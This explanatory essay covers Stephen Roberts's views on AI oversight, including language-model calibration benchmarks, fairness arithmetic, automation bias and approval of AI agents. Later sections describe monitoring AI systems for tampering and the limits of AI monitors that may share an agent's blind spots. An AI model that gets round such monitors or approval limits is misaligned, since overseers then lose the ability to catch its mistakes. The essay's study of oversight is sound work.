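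One reply is that many such decisions include a factual question that does have a probability, such as whether an injury came from a fall. A system can report that probability and leave the decision to the doctor. Roberts drew a similar distinction when he told Frankl-Duval that spotting something unusual is very different from "knowing what the right action to take might be", which depends on a person's appetite for risk. The objection still limits his position, because probabilities suit noisy measurements from telescopes and markets well but may leave out most of what troubles a doctor or a teacher.

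### How well language models report their confidence

A Bayesian model calculates its uncertainty from data. When a user asks a language model how sure it is, the model usually just writes a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, which is not the same as learning how often they are right.

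A model's stated confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always stating its overall accuracy, which doesn't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

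ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered mathematics, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave an answer and a probability that it was right. The researchers scored the results with the Brier score, the average of

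(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would expect to score 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, did worst with 0.367, mostly because it was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation.

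A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. The volunteer answered only 70.5% of the questions correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Always stating 70.5% confidence would have given the volunteer a score of 0.208, while always stating 82.7% would have given Gemini 0.143. So the volunteer gained much more than Gemini did from knowing which answers to doubt. This was one person on one short test, and the results may not hold for newer models.

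The best scores show that a model's stated confidence can be informative, even if it is only generated text. Claude Opus 4.6 generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations that found that models were systematically overconfident and that the wording of the request had large effects on their stated confidence. *Position* (2026), which calls for training models to be more self-consistent, cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs.

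An organisation using these numbers should therefore check them on its own cases, with the wording its staff will use, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. It also has to act on them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. The engineer's range was useful because a low value meant the design went to an expert.

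## Human oversight, testing and accountability

Sending a doubtful case to an expert helps only if the expert would decide better than the machine. When he spoke to Frankl-Duval, Roberts believed that experts in finance would. He liked to think of AI as extracting "actionable insight" from current events and offering plausible ideas about what might happen, "but not necessarily closing the loop" by acting on its own forecasts, because "human, deep-domain knowledge is still a crucial thing in the financial world".

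The undated interview treats quantitative easing and near-zero interest rates as unfamiliar conditions, which suggests the mid-2010s.

### Who decides

Roberts described an arrangement in which the system reads the data, makes a forecast and flags anything unusual, and a person then decides what to do. He said that in an abnormal market, risk-averse people might "pull models and wait and see how things unfold", while others might take a different attitude.

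Two people can therefore accept the same forecast and sensibly act in opposite ways. Suppose a system gives a trade a 60% chance of gaining 10% and a 40% chance of losing 12%. The average result is a gain of 1.2%, with a variance of about 116. One common way to allow for a person's attitude to risk is to score the trade as

average − λ × variance

where a larger λ means a stronger dislike of risk. An investor with λ = 0.005 gets a score of about 0.6 and makes the trade. An investor with λ = 0.02 gets −1.1 and stays out.

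Investors' differing appetites for risk don't rule out automation, because a program could apply either value. But the right value for a particular investor can't be determined from market data, so somebody has to choose it and take responsibility for the losses.

Expert knowledge is a less permanent reason for keeping a person in charge, because machines may acquire more of it. Roberts's wording ("still", "not necessarily") leaves that possibility open, and he was talking only about finance. He doesn't seem to have objected to automatic decisions in principle. The Momentum Transformer, which he helped to build in 2021, automatically sets a position in every contract each day, although its published results come from historical tests, not live trading. Oxford Podcasts' description of the 2018 episode on banking includes the question of what AI means for people who work in the sector, but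 it attributes no view on oversight or regulation to Roberts.

### The payroll forecasts

The system that Roberts discussed with Frankl-Duval forecast US nonfarm payrolls, a monthly measure of the change in employment. *Predicting Economic Indicators from Web Text Using Sentiment Composition* (Levenberg, Pulman and colleagues, 2014), which Roberts co-wrote, describes how such a system works. Roberts and his colleagues collected 6.6 million sentences from nearly 700 news sources, covering 2000 to 2012. Software scored each sentence as positive, negative or neutral by combining the sentiment of its phrases. For example, "unemployment" is negative, "lower unemployment" is positive, and "failed to lower unemployment" is negative again.

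For each source, a simple model turned the month's scores into a forecast of whether payrolls would go up or down. A Bayesian method then combined the forecasts by learning how each source tended to go wrong. Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers. Rises and falls are equally likely beforehand. Source A forecasts a rise, as it does before 70% of actual rises and 40% of falls. Source B forecasts a fall, as it does before 80% of rises but only 30% of falls, so it is usually wrong. The probability of a rise is

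(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

Source B's forecast of a fall now counts as evidence for a rise. The calculation assumes that the sources err independently, so the hidden correlations that Roberts warned about could make it wrong.

The 94% accuracy that Frankl-Duval reported does not appear in the 2014 paper. Levenberg and colleagues tested their forecasts on 24 months, and no number of correct months gives 94% (22 would be 92% and 23 would be 96%). The figure may come from another version of the work. The paper reports an AUC of 0.85, which means the system had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen month with a rise higher than a randomly chosen month with a fall. Predicting that each month would repeat the previous month's direction gave an AUC of 0.54.

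There are two reasons to treat even the 0.85 with care. The researchers tried many combinations of sources, found that the results "varied widely", and published only the best one. Choosing the best combination after the test favours lucky ones, as it does with trading rules. Payrolls also rose in about 70% of the months from 2000 to 2012, so a forecaster who always predicted a rise would have been right about 70% of the time. A 94% success rate would still be well above that, but the improvement would be much smaller than over a coin toss.

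The design lets a human decision-maker examine how the software rated individual sentences, an analysis Levenberg and colleagues describe as "transparent and open to justification or challenge". For example, an economist could see that the software rated a remark about empty shops in a Kansas City suburb as 97% negative, and could object that one suburb is weak evidence of national employment trends.

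### Choosing what counts as fair

Roberts spoke more generally about checking algorithms in a talk to the City Group of Somerville, his Oxford college, probably in 2018. The college's account is undated, but it mentions as news that Google Assistant could book a haircut by telephone, which Google first demonstrated in May 2018.

"You cannot just release algorithms into the wild," Roberts said, because they reinforce stereotypes and biases. They need "controlling, testing, and checking for systemic failures", as their human programmers do. He complained that developers didn't always test AI scientifically for "the corner cases, the failures, the cultural mistakes". His demand for testing and control extends beyond finance, but it doesn't require a person to make every decision.

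He also said that algorithms have "no inbuilt concept of fairness" and that people have to define it mathematically. But there are several reasonable definitions, and they can conflict when the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 60 would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. The lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The table shows the result for group A, followed by three ways of treating group B.

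| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Approval rate | Share of defaulters approved | Share of approved loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 56% | 20% | 86% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 38% | 20% | 63% |
| Group B, same approval rate as A | 30 of 30 | 26 of 70 | 56% | 37% | 54% |
| Group B, same repayment rate as A | 24 of 30 | 4 of 70 | 28% | 6% | 86% |

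With equal error rates, group B gets far fewer loans, and the lender loses money on more of them. With equal approval rates, the lender has to lend to 26 people in group B who will default, even if it identifies every reliable borrower. With equal repayment rates, a person who would default is more than three times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

Even a perfect model, which approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, would not satisfy all three definitions. Its error rates and repayment rates would be the same for both groups, but it would approve 60% of group A and only 30% of group B. With an imperfect model, equal error rates and equal repayment rates conflict with each other as well. Let t be the share of reliable applicants whom the lender approves, f the share of defaulters it approves, v the share of approved loans that borrowers repay, and p the group's base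 rate. Then

f = t × (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v)

If two groups have the same t and v but different base rates, f must also differ, unless the lender never approves a defaulter. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) to show that the conflict comes from arithmetic, not careless programming. The base rates may themselves be unfair, for instance if past discrimination left group B with less secure jobs.

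Roberts is right that a written definition helps with accountability, because a regulator can read it and test whether the lender follows it. But someone must still choose the definition, because the choice can't be determined by mathematics. His quoted remarks don't settle who should choose it.

People also have to interpret the chosen definition. In a February 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux, who studies human oversight, described a hiring system that must select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. From ten men and ten women, it picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails, but inviting a fourth woman would raise the figure to 100%. The person checking the system may think three against four is fair enough, or may object and then hear from a supervisor that it's "roughly the same".

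Ali Shah, who advises companies on AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that businesses now start from their own goals and values and no longer leave the choice of fairness measure to technical staff. Shah's colleague Maxine Setiawan was less confident that this happens. The developer often works for a software company far removed from the recruiters who use the product, and those recruiters may not know how to recognise an unfair result. A rejected candidate is even less likely to know who is responsible. An employer could fix this by recording who chose the fairness measure, why, and who can change it.

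Roberts did not expect the law to solve such problems quickly. In the Somerville talk he called current advances "beyond society's ability to adapt and legislate". He repeated the complaint about legislation in an article for *The Somerville Magazine 2024*, where he also objected that large language models "often lack transparency" and called the workings of Meta's AI "a closely guarded secret". He hoped that universities, where philosophers and scientists can work together, would give governments evidence. He also wanted "honest and humble" algorithms, and urged people to embrace AI while "staying fiercely vigilant".

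Vigilance is harder for people who can't see inside a system or afford to test it. Roberts raised part of this problem in the earlier talk, when he said that AI "is not democratic" because people, companies and countries differ in how much data and computing power they can afford.

### Watching for compromised systems

A model that passed every test before release can go wrong later if somebody tampers with it. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection* describes a research programme on this problem, which Roberts directs. Ordinary cybersecurity combines prevention, detection and recovery. According to the school, researchers were doing a great deal to prevent attacks on AI systems but had no specific methods for detecting attackers who had already got in.

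The programme aims to build a tool that continuously monitors an AI system. The tool would look for signs of attack in the system's data, models and algorithms, and in its interactions with other software and users. The researchers also want to build a database of attacks and responses to test how well detection works on different kinds of model. In *Oxford Engineers to contribute to two new Oxford Martin programmes*, from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, Roberts spoke of looking for "tell-tale signs of compromise at all points of the AI lifecycle".

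The school's description lists no results, but related work continues. Roberts and the cybersecurity professor Sadie Creese supervise a doctoral student who studies how AI systems can withstand attack, partly by using interpretability, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Benjamin Etheridge*. Roberts also spoke in March 2025 about the security of AI on small, low-power devices, according to Oxford Brookes University's *Decoding Deep Learning*.

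The programme's plan to measure detection accuracy is important because attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. It catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless events. Staff will then receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real, and after a few weeks they may stop looking closely. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 110,000 harmless events.

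Even an excellent detector of this kind would not help if a lender had chosen an unfair rule, because the model would be working as the lender intended.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain high-risk systems. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux said the overseer is sometimes "the last line of defense". He also cited research showing that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. That trust is misplaced if the overseer rarely catches errors.

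There is good evidence that people defer to machines too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers planted the errors, better AI since 2023 doesn't make the finding obsolete. More accurate systems will make fewer mistakes, but people may also have less reason to look for them.

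*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with AI advice. Participants used an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were at tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The assistant's advice improved their decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

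Interpretability can also make human oversight less effective. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prices, while others saw only the prices. Those who could see the calculations were worse at spotting and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

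This result counts against Roberts's case for interpretability, which depends on people being able to use what they see. It doesn't defeat the case, because an auditor who spends a week on a model has a different job from someone pricing one flat after another. But a company can't assume that showing staff how a model works will make them better at overseeing it.

Making people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first, looks more promising. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs with 199 people and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a firm that judges designs by user satisfaction may remove them.

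Laux doubts that training staff with two sheets of paper warning about bias and errors would achieve much unless someone tested the staff afterwards. An employer could copy the mammography experiment by slipping cases with known errors into the normal workload and counting how many its staff catch.

Referring only uncertain cases to a person can leave more time to review each one carefully. Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 40 of them are among its 100 least certain predictions. A reviewer who reads those 100 carefully and catches 80% of the mistakes corrects 32, while one who skims all 1,000 and catches 30% corrects 15. The careful reviewer never sees the other ten mistakes, where the model's predictions were more certain, so somebody should also check a random sample of the remaining cases.

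Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. If a supervisor can dismiss every objection to the hiring system, the reviewer mainly serves to take the blame. Laux cited the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The term compares the reviewer to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the reviewer protects the technology rather than the passengers.

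Laux's example was a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television show. The driver took all the legal blame. Laux did not excuse the driver, but asked why Uber had designed a job in which a person sat all day watching a car that usually drove well. A fair system would hold the driver responsible for watching television and Uber responsible for how it designed the job.

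### Approving the work of agents

Roberts's arrangement for finance assumes that the machine only gives advice, but AI agents carry out long series of actions themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon has grown rapidly, and agents can now finish some jobs that would take a person a day or more.

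If an agent needed approval for each step that would take a person one minute, an eight-hour task would require 480 approvals. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take four hours, half the time a person would need to do the task. The reviewer would probably also stop reading the requests before approving them.

Laux said in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that agents work too fast for people to supervise them meaningfully without technical tools, and compared technology watching technology to "a hall of mirrors". Shah favoured using separate AI systems to find the riskiest cases so that people could concentrate on those. Such tools help only if they catch the agent's mistakes, and a monitor with similar training may share the agent's blind spots. People also have to test the monitor on planted errors.

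A person can still make the most important decisions before the agent starts, by setting its goal, limiting its access to money and data, and requiring approval for anything that would be hard to undo. In finance, for example, they could let the agent research trades all night but not place one above a fixed amount. The person setting that limit makes the same judgement about risk that Roberts wanted to leave to the investor, but has to make it before knowing which trades the agent will propose.
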